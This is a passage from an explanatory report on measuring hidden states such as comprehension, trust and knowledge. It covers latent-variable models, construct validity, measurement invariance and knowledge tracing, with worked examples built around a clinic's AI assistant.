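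### States that are present or absent

The first example assumed that the patient either understood or did not. Statisticians call these two groups, people who understand and people who don't, latent classes. The unknowns in a latent-class model are the share of people in each class and the probability of each response within each class.

A model with two classes and three yes-or-no indicators has seven unknowns. One is the share of patients who understand, and the other six are the pass rates on each indicator for patients who understand and for those who do not. The data are the frequencies of the eight possible patterns of passes and failures. Because these frequencies sum to one, only seven are independent.

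Suppose a clinic adds a pill count to "Yes, I understand" and the restatement. If 90% of patients who understand and 20% of the others get the pill count right, and the earlier rates hold for the other two checks, about 444 of 1,000 patients will pass all three, and 436 of these will understand. Fitting the model reverses this calculation, estimating the seven unknowns from the eight counts. If it works, the clinic gets the checks' error rates without having to know which patients understand.

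Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, use a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to establish when such a solution is unique. For two classes and three yes-or-no indicators, both classes must have members, the responses must be independent within each class, and every indicator must have different pass rates in the two classes. If patients said yes equally often whether or not they understood, the clinic would learn nothing from that indicator, and the other two would not be enough to give a unique solution.

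A model can have fewer unknowns than independent frequencies and still not be identifiable. Allman and colleagues cite Leo Goodman's example of a model with three classes and four yes-or-no indicators, which has 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, yet infinitely many solutions fit. Five indicators are enough for three or four classes, apart from exceptional values that are very unlikely to arise.

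The theorem also assumes that the number of classes is known. Some patients can recite an instruction but can't apply it, and they may well be a third class. A two-class model has to group them with either the patients who understand or those who don't, and three indicators are too few to identify all three classes.

### What else the answers have in common

All of these models assume conditional independence, also called local independence, which means that once the hidden state is fixed, one answer carries no information about another. The calculations above multiply the probabilities of separate answers, which would be wrong without this assumption.

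An assistant could easily violate the independence assumption by asking the same question repeatedly. If it treats ten yeses as independent, its estimated probability that the patient understands rises from 0.60 to 0.97, even though whatever led her to say yes the first time probably led her to say it the other nine times too.

Other causes are harder to spot. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) points out that a student's health and emotional state on the day of a test can affect all their answers. Answers to questions about the same reading passage may also be correlated for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured.

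Mood can do this to a trust questionnaire without leaving any trace in the fit. Suppose that three questions about trust have the same correlations as before, 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, and that the answers really depend on two independent things:

| Question | Loading on trust | Loading on mood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The first correlation is then 0.64 × 0.56 + 0.48 × 0.42 = 0.56, the same as before, and the other two are also unchanged. A one-factor model fitted to these answers gives loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and a reliability of 0.74. But its factor is now a mixture of trust and mood, with mood making up 36% of its variance. Trust accounts for only about 48% of the variance in the total score, so a developer who read the reliability as a measure of how well the questionnaire captures trust would badly overestimate it.

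More questions won't help if mood affects them all in the same proportions. Suppose instead that two of the three questions have nearly identical wording, which raises their correlation from 0.56 to 0.66. The model still fits perfectly, but the loadings become 0.87, 0.76 and 0.55. The two similar questions now look like better measures of trust, and the third looks like a worse one.

Analysts can add terms to the model for a known source of dependence. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models* includes a separate effect for each day, which is possible because the students take tests on many days. A clinic with only one questionnaire from each patient cannot separate the effect of her mood that day from the effect of her trust.

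### Three explanations of the same correlations

The models so far rely on the reflective reading, in which the hidden state causes the indicators, but answers may correlate for other reasons. In the formative reading, the indicators make up the state, as income, education and occupation make up socioeconomic status. In the network reading, which Denny Borsboom and other psychologists have developed, the indicators cause one another. *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* illustrates this with depression, in which insomnia may cause fatigue and fatigue may lead to a loss of interest. The symptoms then correlate even if no single underlying condition causes them all.

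The choice of reading matters to anyone who wants to improve people's lives. Suppose the assistant encourages the patient to join a walking group, and her rating of her friendships rises from 5 to 7 out of 10. Her other answers on VanderWeele's questionnaire, which has 12 questions in its longer form, stay the same.

If flourishing is a hidden cause of all the answers and only one answer has changed, her flourishing has not improved, because a real improvement would have raised the other answers too. In the formative reading, the answers define flourishing, so hers has improved. If it is the plain average of the 12 answers, a two-point rise in one answer raises it by 2/12, or about 0.17 points, even if the others stay the same. If the answers form a network, the new friendships may improve her mood, her health and her sense of purpose, and the eventual gain could be much larger than 0.17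 points.

Each reading has some support. VanderWeele's definition of flourishing, in which all aspects of a person's life are good, sounds formative, and *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* builds a composite score from five of his domains. But that study also used correlations between items to help choose three for each domain, which makes most sense if each domain is a hidden cause of its own items, because the parts of a composite need not correlate. There is also some evidence for a network. *Connecting the dots* describes a study that followed 151 people over time and suggested that feeling satisfied helps to trigger cheerfulness and other parts of well-being. The sample is small, though, and following people over time gives weaker evidence of causation than an experiment.

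Correlations between the indicators can't settle the matter. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, prove that for yes-or-no indicators, standard models of a common cause and of a network are mathematically equivalent. The network model comes from physics, where it describes magnets that pull one another into line. In its simplest form, the probability of a pattern includes a term e^(s²), where s is proportional to the sum of the indicators. The mathematician Mark Kac used an identity that rewrites this term with an extra variable t:

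e^(s²) = (1/√π) ∫ e^(−t² + 2st) dt

The left side has no hidden variable, while on the right t acts on each indicator separately, as a common cause would. Kruis and Maris show that both are also equivalent to a third model, in which independent indicators jointly produce an effect and the researcher studies only cases where the effect occurred. The fit of a one-factor model is therefore no evidence that the factor exists as a cause.

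Evidence from outside the questionnaire can rule out some of these explanations. If a treatment affects the indicators only through F, it must change them in proportion to their loadings. Such a treatment that raises F by half a standard deviation must raise the clinic's three test scores by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove that the same proportions must hold for any other variable whose only link to the indicators is through F, and turn this into a statistical test.

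They applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, using data on 12,135 people from the American Health and Retirement Study and whether they died within four years. An earlier analysis of that study had found that higher ratings on four of the scale's five statements went with a 15% to 28% lower risk of death. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the difference was only 2%. If a single hidden satisfaction accounted for all the links with mortality, a mismatch as large as the one they found would arise by chance in about one in 90 billion samples.

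The single factor that Diener and colleagues found may still fairly summarize how the answers correlate. But the result is strong evidence against treating life satisfaction, as this scale measures it, as one underlying cause with uniform effects. It does not show which alternative is right. There could be several hidden factors, or the things that the separate statements describe could have direct effects. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt don't think the scale should be abandoned, because people's satisfaction with their lives is worth knowing about even if it isn't one thing.

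### What to call the factor

The correlations do not determine whether a high value of F means more or less of the trait. Loadings of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6 reproduce them as well as the positive values do. In an example from University of Toronto slides, the factor behind mathematics tests could be ability or inability, and the choice is left to the reader ("You decide"). Latent classes have the same ambiguity, because swapping the labels "understands" and "does not understand" leaves the model's fit unchanged.

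That choice is easy in practice, since people who comprehend more should score higher on comprehension tests. It is much harder to show that the factor is comprehension and not general reading ability, a good memory or patience with tests. Any of these could produce correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

In *Position*, a paper against giving AI systems psychological tests designed for humans, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) imagine strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may well display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Similarly, a factor model will give every patient a score on F, whatever F is. Fit statistics measure how closely the model reproduces the data, so they would be identical if the clinic renamed the factor "patience". Evidence for the name has to come from outside the model, such as whether high scorers go on to take their medicine correctly.

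## How can anyone tell whether a score measures what it is named after?

Comprehension and trust can't be measured directly, so researchers have to judge a score by whether it behaves as theory predicts. Cronbach and Meehl set out how to do this in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

In one imaginary example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. If a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone could object that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also hate failing. More evidence can help decide between the two. The scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety would account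 for all these results.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the set of laws that connect a construct to observable things and to other constructs. For the patient's comprehension, the network might predict that people who receive a clear explanation score higher than those who receive a muddled one, that high scorers make fewer dosing mistakes, and that scores are only weakly related to how politely people write.

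If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the score, the measure it was compared with, or the theory. If it succeeds, people with different theories may still disagree about whether the score measures what it is named after. A trust score that falls whenever a robot drops a glass will satisfy someone who thinks trust is about performance, but not someone who thinks it also depends on the designers' motives.

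A measure can end up better than the judgement it was first checked against. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold, and later trusted them over their skin because the readings were more regular and fitted a theory of heat. Similarly, a clinic might first check an assistant's comprehension scores against nurses' opinions, then come to prefer the scores if they predict dosing mistakes better.

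Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is, not just declare it valid. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Then at least 16% (0.40²) of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant, and creativity accounts for at most 84%. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a puzzle that takes some creativity, a tentative lower bound on creativity's share is 36% (0.60²). The lower bound is tentative because the test and the puzzle may share something other than creativity.

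### Trust and satisfaction, each measured twice

Two measures can also agree because they use the same method. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed detecting this by measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

Suppose the clinic measures patients' trust in the assistant and their satisfaction with it, using a questionnaire and a record of behaviour for each. The behavioural measure of trust is how often patients follow its advice without checking, and that of satisfaction is how often they come back to it. These correlations are invented:

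| | Trust, survey | Satisfaction, survey | Trust, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, survey | 0.65 | | |
| Trust, behaviour | 0.30 | 0.14 | |
| Satisfaction, behaviour | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The survey and behavioural measures of trust correlate at 0.30, and those of satisfaction at 0.28. This is convergent evidence, meaning that different measures of the same construct agree to some extent. There is also some discriminant evidence, meaning that measures of different constructs agree less, because a survey of one construct and a behavioural measure of the other correlate at only 0.14 or 0.12. But the trust survey correlates far more with the satisfaction survey (0.65) than with the behavioural measure of trust (0.30), which is a reason to doubt that it measures trust.

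Perhaps satisfied patients simply do trust the assistant more. If a survey and a behavioural record have nothing in common except trust and satisfaction, the table gives an estimate of how closely the two constructs are related:

√[(0.14 × 0.12) / (0.30 × 0.28)] = √0.20 ≈ 0.45

Even perfect surveys would then correlate at only 0.45, so part of the 0.65 must come from the shared method, perhaps because some patients give high marks to everything. The low correlation of 0.30 is harder to interpret, since reliance also depends on the stakes.

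### Five kinds of evidence

American test developers work from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations publish jointly. Sireci and Padilla list the five kinds of evidence it calls for: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. This evidence applies to a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, so a comprehension score that is good enough for deciding when to explain again may not be good enough for ranking doctors by how well they explain.

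Pharmacists could check the content of a comprehension test by listing everything a patient needs to be able to do with the medicine and comparing the list with the assistant's questions. An assistant that asks only how many tablets to take would miss patients who get the frequency wrong, which was the more common mistake among the 400 hospital patients described earlier.

Evidence about response processes shows how people arrive at their answers. Patients may scroll up and copy the instruction, so a developer could hide the explanation before asking the question and see how far the scores fall. If a language model marks the answers, the developer should also check its marking, for example by correcting the spelling in an answer and seeing whether the mark rises. In one test of reasoning about data, described by Cronbach and Meehl, scores depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably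 true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question.

The internal structure of a test should match the theory behind it. If trust has separate parts for performance, process and purpose, as Lee and See's account suggests, then answers about purpose should correlate more strongly with one another than with answers about performance. High correlations among all the items support the test only if the theory predicts them. Developers often report such correlations as a strength, but Cronbach and Meehl warn that they can lower validity.

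Experiments are especially useful for testing how a score relates to other variables. A developer could randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to a version of the assistant that makes obvious mistakes, and their trust scores should drop. Comprehension scores should predict pill counts two weeks later, but a perfect match would be suspicious, since patients who understand the instructions also skip doses because of side effects or cost. Similarly, Cronbach and Meehl say that churchgoers should score higher than other people on a scale of attitudes to the church, but that the two groups should overlap.

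Another check is to have the assistant rehearse the test question with patients, which will raise their scores. If they also make fewer dosing mistakes, the rehearsal taught them something and the score reflected it. If not, the score has probably measured only practice at the question.

Finally, suppose the clinic ends each conversation once the comprehension score passes a threshold. Evidence about consequences would include whether patients then take their medicine correctly, and whether patients who write in a second language have to keep answering questions about things they already understand.

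Few measures get this much scrutiny, even in psychology. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that the term "construct validity" is widely used but few researchers quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Must the attribute cause the score?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. The *Standards* treat validity as a matter of how well evidence supports an interpretation, but *The end of construct validity* (Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues, 2009) treats it as a property of the instrument, which either is or isn't sensitive to the attribute.

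An AI system might estimate patients' comprehension from their vocabulary and spelling. Educated patients probably do understand instructions better on average, so the estimates might correlate with restatements, pill counts and everything else in the network. But when a patient learns what "twice a day" means, her vocabulary and spelling stay the same, so the estimate does too. On Borsboom's definition, it is therefore not a valid measure of comprehension, however strong its correlations. Cronbach and Meehl's approach can also expose the problem, because it includes experiments, but a developer who collected only correlations could easily miss it.

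The causal view requires an explanation of how the attribute produces the responses. The tray and beads meet this requirement well. A patient who understands "twice a day" puts beads in two of the compartments because that is what she thinks the instruction means. VanderWeele's flourishing questionnaire meets it much less well. If the answers define flourishing, or if they cause one another, then no single attribute produces them all and the total can't be valid in this sense. The *Standards* could still support a more modest interpretation of the total, such as a summary of how people judge different parts of their lives.

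One objection to this definition is that nobody can see whether a hidden attribute exists or causes anything. In another paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh deliberately set this problem aside. They distinguish what it means for a test to be valid from how anyone can know it is valid, how to investigate its validity, and when it is ethical to use its scores. A researcher who accepts their definition therefore still needs most of the evidence described above, but would give more weight to experiments that change the attribute.

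### Do bad consequences make a measure invalid?

The psychologist Samuel Messick thought the bad consequences of using a score can count against its validity, not just against the ethics of using it. He considered consequences fundamental to validity because they reflect values that help shape how people understand the construct. Jacobs and Wallach follow him and include "consequential validity" among their seven aspects of construct validity.

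Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a kitchen designer who measures a client's standing height to decide how high the worktop should be. If the client uses a wheelchair, the worktop may be out of reach. They count this against using standing height in that context. Someone who agrees with Borsboom could reply that the measurement was accurate and that the mistake was to design the kitchen around it.

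The *Standards* take a middle position, counting a harmful consequence against an interpretation only if it can be traced to a fault in the measurement, such as leaving out part of the construct or picking up something irrelevant. *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, a briefing from AERA, one of the publishers, lists a clearer account of the role of consequences among the changes in the 2014 edition.

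The middle position is probably the most useful for a developer. Suppose patients with limited English get low comprehension scores, and the clinic makes them all wait two hours for a pharmacist. The wait is equally bad whatever explains the low scores. If these patients understand the instructions as well as anyone else, their grammar is lowering their scores, and the scoring needs fixing. If they understand less, the score may be fine, and the clinic needs more pharmacists or a translated leaflet.

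### Does a 7 mean the same thing everywhere?

A score that penalises grammar lacks measurement invariance, which requires people in the same hidden state to give the same distribution of responses whatever group they belong to. To test for invariance across countries, researchers usually add an intercept to the factor model:

Xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢF + εᵢ

The intercept τᵢ (tau) is the average answer to question i from people whose F is zero. Researchers check whether the same questions reflect the same factor in every country (configural invariance), then whether the loadings λᵢ are equal (metric invariance), and then whether the intercepts are equal (scalar invariance). With equal loadings, they can compare how strongly satisfaction is related to income in different countries. To compare average satisfaction, they also need equal intercepts.

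Suppose people in one country find it boastful to agree strongly that their lives are excellent, so they answer three of the five statements on the Satisfaction with Life Scale half a point lower than equally satisfied people elsewhere. Their average total will be 1.5 points lower on a scale that runs from 5 to 35, and the country will look less satisfied than it is.

In 2017 Jang, Kim and colleagues tested the scale in 26 countries. The factor structure and loadings were similar enough everywhere, but the intercepts differed too much for three of the five statements, the ones about having excellent conditions of life, having got the important things one wants, and wanting to change almost nothing if one could live again. Jang and colleagues used the other two statements to put the countries on a common scale before comparing them, a correction that is missing when countries are ranked by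 raw totals.

These tests can't detect a cultural bias that shifts the answers to each question in proportion to its loading. Suppose three questions have loadings on satisfaction of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If modesty lowers the answers in one country by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, the averages look exactly as they would if satisfaction were half a standard deviation lower there. No amount of data from the same questions can separate the two explanations. The method finds differences between questions, so it needs at least some questions that culture doesn't affect.

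### Computer scientists take up the theory

Jacobs and Wallach wanted to bring this theory to computer scientists, who usually judge a model by how well it predicts data it hasn't seen. They applied ordinary questions about reliability and validity to well-known cases of unfairness rather than running a new experiment.

For example, many American school districts rate teachers with models based on changes in their students' test scores. Tim Clifford, a respected teacher with over 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is very unlikely to change that much in a year, so this suggests poor test–retest reliability, meaning that repeated measurements differ even though what they measure hasn't changed. Sarah Wysocki got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents, which is a failure of convergence.

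A score's agreement with another measure is good evidence only if that other measure has already been shown to be sound. COMPAS, a system that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It would probably agree with other scores that rely on arrests, but all of them would count false arrests as crimes and miss crimes that led to no arrest.

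COMPAS was also at the centre of a dispute about fairness. Julia Angwin and other journalists showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed it, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups.

Both can be true, as a comprehension test with full measurement invariance shows. Suppose that in every group, 85% of patients who understand the instructions pass the test and so do 15% of those who don't. In one group 80% of patients understand, and in another 50% do. The probability that someone who passed really understands is then

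First group: 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.03) ≈ 0.96

Second group: 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.075) = 0.85

The error rates are equal, but a pass means different things in the two groups. For a pass to mean the same thing in both, the error rates would have to differ. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people who disagree about which kind of equality matters have different ideas of fairness, so their disagreement is about values and more mathematics won't resolve it.

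They also argue that better validation could have prevented some of these harms. This is plausible for the model that predicted healthcare costs instead of needs, because comparing its predictions with patients' actual health exposed the problem. But the right check is easier to see afterwards, and they do not test whether developers who use their framework build fairer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that judge other systems' output.

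### When an AI system produces the measure

Researchers now often measure social concepts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent a text. A common shortcut is to take the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and to treat a low value as a sign of novelty or creativity. *The Proxy Presumption* shows how badly this can go even if the embedding neatly separates the concept from the topic. Suppose two papers have completely unrelated ideas, represented by perpendicular vectors of length 1, but the same topic, represented by identical vectors of length 3. Their cosine similarity is

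(0 + 9) / (√10 × √10) = 0.9

so a paper with an entirely new idea would look like a copy.

Real embeddings mix traits such as comprehension and fluency, and the paper adapts a known mathematical result to explain why. Suppose comprehension c and fluency z are independent and both follow a standard bell curve. Then (c + z)/√2 and (c − z)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. A model that learns only from the texts can describe them equally well with either pair, so the texts alone can't determine which pair includes comprehension as a separate number. If a researcher picks (c + z)/√2 and names it "comprehension", half of its variance comes from fluency.

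The proof depends on these assumptions about the hidden factors and on training without labels or experiments. Examples that experts have marked as high or low can help identify the right direction. The paper also proposes having a language model rewrite each text to remove the construct while keeping the topic, then subtracting the rewritten text's score from the original's. It presents its validation protocol, which includes the convergent and discriminant checks described above, as a starting point for discussion and not an established standard.

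Dell and Rambachan worry about having too many measures. A language model can draft dozens of plausible definitions of trust and apply each to millions of texts. Different definitions may lead to different conclusions, and a researcher could, even without meaning to, choose the one that gives the most interesting result.

They recommend narrowing the choice with the nomological network, the set of relationships that theory predicts between a concept and other things. A measure of trust, for example, should correlate with the things that theory connects to trust, and shouldn't merely reproduce income or the quality of institutions. Each prediction rules out some candidates, though usually several will remain. When the theory is weak, a prediction may fail because the theory is wrong. In this part of their review, they argue from older work in psychology, and they say that statistical methods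 are much better developed for checking whether an AI system applies a chosen definition correctly.

Errors can also accumulate when several AI systems contribute to one score. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, looks at tests of AI agents in which one system may write the tasks, another plays the user and a third marks the results. He proposes that the validity of the whole is at most the product of the validities of the three stages:

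V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban calls this a conceptual bound and does not claim to have proved it. Multiplication is correct in some simple cases. For example, scores obtained with simulated users might correlate at 0.80 with scores obtained with real users, and automated marks might correlate at 0.75 with the correct marks for the simulated conversations. If the errors are unrelated, the overall correlation is then 0.60. Caban expects the true figure to be lower than his bound when all the systems come from one provider and share its biases. He could not calculate a total for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined, because none had the data needed to estimate the loss at the marking stage.

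His survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents gives firmer evidence about a narrower problem. In 26 of them, he found no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. This correction matters a lot when most answers pass. Two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa is a common corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If two raters with that pass rate actually agree 85% of the time, their kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17.

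Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so 26 out of 55 is not an estimate of the rate across the whole field. He and three language models coded the papers independently and agreed well on which ones lacked a corrected measure (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on whether each paper's measure was missing, incomplete or unsuited to its design. Individual raters found such problems in 60.7% to 84.4% of cases.

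Even perfect agreement among judges would leave the earlier stages unchecked. Caban cites an experiment in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. If a simulated patient always asks sensible questions and admits when she is confused, several judges may agree that the assistant explained the medicine well, yet all be wrong about how it would do with a real patient who says yes even when she is confused.

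## How can a system infer what a learner understands?

For over thirty years, tutoring software has had to infer what people understand. A tutoring program usually gets many more answers from each student than the clinic's assistant gets from a patient. But the student keeps learning, so an estimate that was right on Monday may be too low by Wednesday. After every exercise, knowledge tracing allows for the chance that the student has just learned something, much as the assistant had to allow for the chance that explaining the dose again had worked.

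### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The program in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* contains several hundred programming rules and works through each exercise along with the student. It estimates the probability that the student has learned each rule, and updates the estimate whenever the student has a chance to apply that rule. *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) gives the standard account of this method, which researchers now call Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT).

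In BKT a learner either knows a skill or doesn't, and each skill has four probabilities. For example, the skill might be working out how many tablets to pack for a trip. In this example, with invented numbers, 40% of patients can do it before any practice (prior knowledge). Patients who have the skill still get 10% of exercises wrong (slip), and those who lack it get 20% right (guess). Each exercise teaches the skill to 20% of the patients who lacked it (learning).

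If a patient's first answer is correct, Bayes' rule gives

P(knows | correct) = (0.90 × 0.40) / (0.90 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

There is still a 0.25 chance that she didn't know the skill, but the exercise may just have taught her, so the learning step adds a fifth of that:

0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.80

If her answer is wrong, then

P(knows | wrong) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.04 / 0.52 ≈ 0.08

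and the learning step raises this to 0.26. The next exercise starts from 0.80 or 0.26. A second correct answer in a row takes the belief to 0.96, and a tutor with a mastery threshold of 0.95 would move on to something else.

Wrong answers never reduce the belief to zero. A formula in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) shows that, with these numbers, an endless run of wrong answers would leave the belief at 0.23, because the model always includes some chance that the student learned the skill from the latest exercise. *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* points out that the model also typically assumes students never forget a skill. That may be tolerable within one lesson, but it would be a bad assumption about a patient six months into a prescription.

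### The same answers, but different knowledge

Developers have to estimate the four probabilities from students' answers. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, showed that very different values can predict the same performance. In their three examples, the slip probability is always 0.05 and the learning probability 0.10:

| | Prior knowledge | Guess | Correct first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
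| No guessing | 0.56 | 0.00 | 53% |
| Some guessing | 0.36 | 0.30 | 53% |
| Frequent guessing | 0.01 | 0.53 | 53% |

If 53% of students get the first exercise right, over half of them may know the skill, or hardly any may know it and many may be guessing. A tutor that assumes frequent guessing would set about eight more exercises before judging the skill mastered than one that assumes no guessing (32 instead of 24, by Beck and Chang's count).

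The percentages stay equal at every later exercise too, and van de Sande's reply explains why. Averaged over students, the chance of a correct answer after j exercises is

P(correct) = 1 − S − A(1 − T)ʲ, where A = (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)

Here S is slip, T is learning, G is guess and L₀ is prior knowledge. G and L₀ appear only inside A, which is about 0.42 in all three examples. An average curve therefore can't show whether many students know the skill or many are guessing.

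But a tutor has records of individual students as well as averages. Suppose a student gets the first exercise right. If students never guess, she must know the skill, so her chance of getting the next one right is 0.95. With some guessing it is 0.74, and with frequent guessing 0.58. Enough of these records would show which of the three is correct. Van de Sande concludes that the identifiability problem disappears when developers fit the model to individual sequences of answers, as long as the sequences include both right and wrong answers. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, agree that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions.

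Doroudi and Brunskill think people have confused this with another problem, semantic model degeneracy, in which the best-fitting parameter values contradict what the parameters are supposed to mean. For example, if guess is 0.60 and slip is 0.50, a correct answer lowers the belief that the student knows the skill from 0.40 to 0.36 before the learning step. They show that such values can arise when students learn in a different way than BKT assumes. More data won't necessarily help, since the values may be the best fit of a wrong model.

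Fitting BKT to Beck and Chang's own data produced some very strange estimates. The data came from 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, who read aloud to a program called the Reading Tutor. Beck and Chang treated each of 3,532 English words as a separate skill and fitted the model twice, once from ordinary starting values and once with priors that favoured plausible values, such as those implying slow but steady learning. The model implied that a child would need 5,306 practices to master the word "Rome" when fitted without the priors, but only 16 when fitted with them.

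Yet the two versions predicted new children's reading about equally well. Beck and Chang measured this by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen correct response a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.614 without priors and 0.620 with them.

Sensible learning curves aren't much evidence for the second version, because the priors were meant to produce them. A better check was whether the children seemed to know common words more often than rare ones at the start. Word frequency accounted for 16% of the variance in estimated prior knowledge with the priors and 1% without them, even though Beck and Chang had given every word the same priors. Cronbach and Meehl asked for this kind of outside evidence.

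### What deep knowledge tracing changed

In 2015 Chris Piech and colleagues replaced BKT's four probabilities with a recurrent neural network. The network reads a student's exercises and results in order and keeps a running summary of them as a list of numbers. It is trained to predict the student's next answer. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) explains that BKT keeps a separate mastery variable for each skill, whereas the network learns its own representation of the student. The network can therefore pick up patterns that BKT has no parameter for, such as practice with fractions making percentages easier.

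The drawback is that nobody has defined what the numbers in these networks mean. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* describes such networks as fast and flexible but uninterpretable. A developer can use the predicted chance of a correct answer as an estimate of knowledge, but that chance also depends on how hard the question is, how easy it is to guess, and whether the student has help.

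Better predictions can come from any of these. A student who copies every answer from a friend is extremely easy to predict, and a network that learned this would correctly predict her next answer but would have learned nothing about what she can do alone. Beck and Chang had already objected to treating accurate predictions as evidence of an accurate model of the student. The Reading Tutor shows why, since results as far apart as 16 and 5,306 practices came with AUCs that differed by only 0.006.

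### Tracing knowledge from a conversation

In a conversation, the evidence is harder to extract because students ask questions, change the subject and give half-answers. In *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) prompt a language model to read the conversation and judge the student's ability in one word. They measure how much more likely the model is to answer "GOOD" than "BAD". They estimate the difficulty of the tutor's next question in the same way, using "HARD" and "EASY". An item response curve then converts the gap between ability and difficulty into the probability that the student will reply correctly.

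They trained and tested this on two sets of mathematics dialogues. One came from real students on the learning platform Eedi, and the other from human tutors talking to students that GPT-3.5 simulated. For comparison, they also tested deep knowledge tracing and LLMKT, a 2025 model that reads the dialogue but has no separate estimate of difficulty. The AUC scores were:

| | Real students | Simulated students |
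|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.547 | 0.631 |
| LLMKT | 0.649 | 0.760 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 0.653 | 0.766 |

The models improved a lot when they read the words in the dialogues, but very little when they estimated difficulty separately. Even the best model was far from reliable with real students. It did much better with simulated ones, which is a reason to worry about testing a tutor only on simulations, though the two sets of dialogues also differ in other ways. In both sets, a language model decided which replies counted as correct.

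Huang and colleagues value their model mainly because people can interpret it. Its ability estimates rise smoothly as students practise a skill, which fits theories of gradual learning, while LLMKT's estimates fluctuate. But a rising curve is weak evidence that a student is learning. In one of their examples, a student answers five questions about a bar diagram and gets one right, while the estimate of his ability climbs from 0.22 to 0.63. They think he was learning from the tutor's hints despite his mistakes. He may have been, but a model that had only learned to raise its estimate as a conversation went on would produce the same curve. A short test afterwards, without hints, would have helped to show whether he had learned the skill.

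Even a good estimate of what a learner understands is useful only if the tutor acts on it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* treats whether the tutor does so as the real test of a learner model, and cites a 2025 study by Borchers and Shou that found LLM tutors had limited sensitivity to students' errors.

### When the answer comes from an AI

All these methods treat a correct answer as evidence of knowledge, which works only if people who lack the knowledge usually get the answer wrong. Suppose the patient can ask a chatbot how many tablets to pack. Her chance of a correct answer without knowing the skill may rise from 0.20 to 0.80, and then

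P(knows | correct) = (0.90 × 0.40) / (0.90 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.36 / 0.84 ≈ 0.43

The same correct answer that raised the belief from 0.40 to 0.75 now barely moves it.

A tutoring system can allow for help that it can detect. According to the course notes *KT Learning Lab 1*, BKT systems usually count a request for help as a wrong answer. But they can't detect that a learner is using a chatbot in another window. If the guess probability is still set to 0.20, two correct answers will raise the estimated probability that the learner knows the skill from 0.40 to 0.96, and the system will mark the skill as mastered. If the learner copied both answers and learned nothing from them, the answers are no evidence either way, and the estimate should still be 0.40.

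### What students can do when the AI is gone

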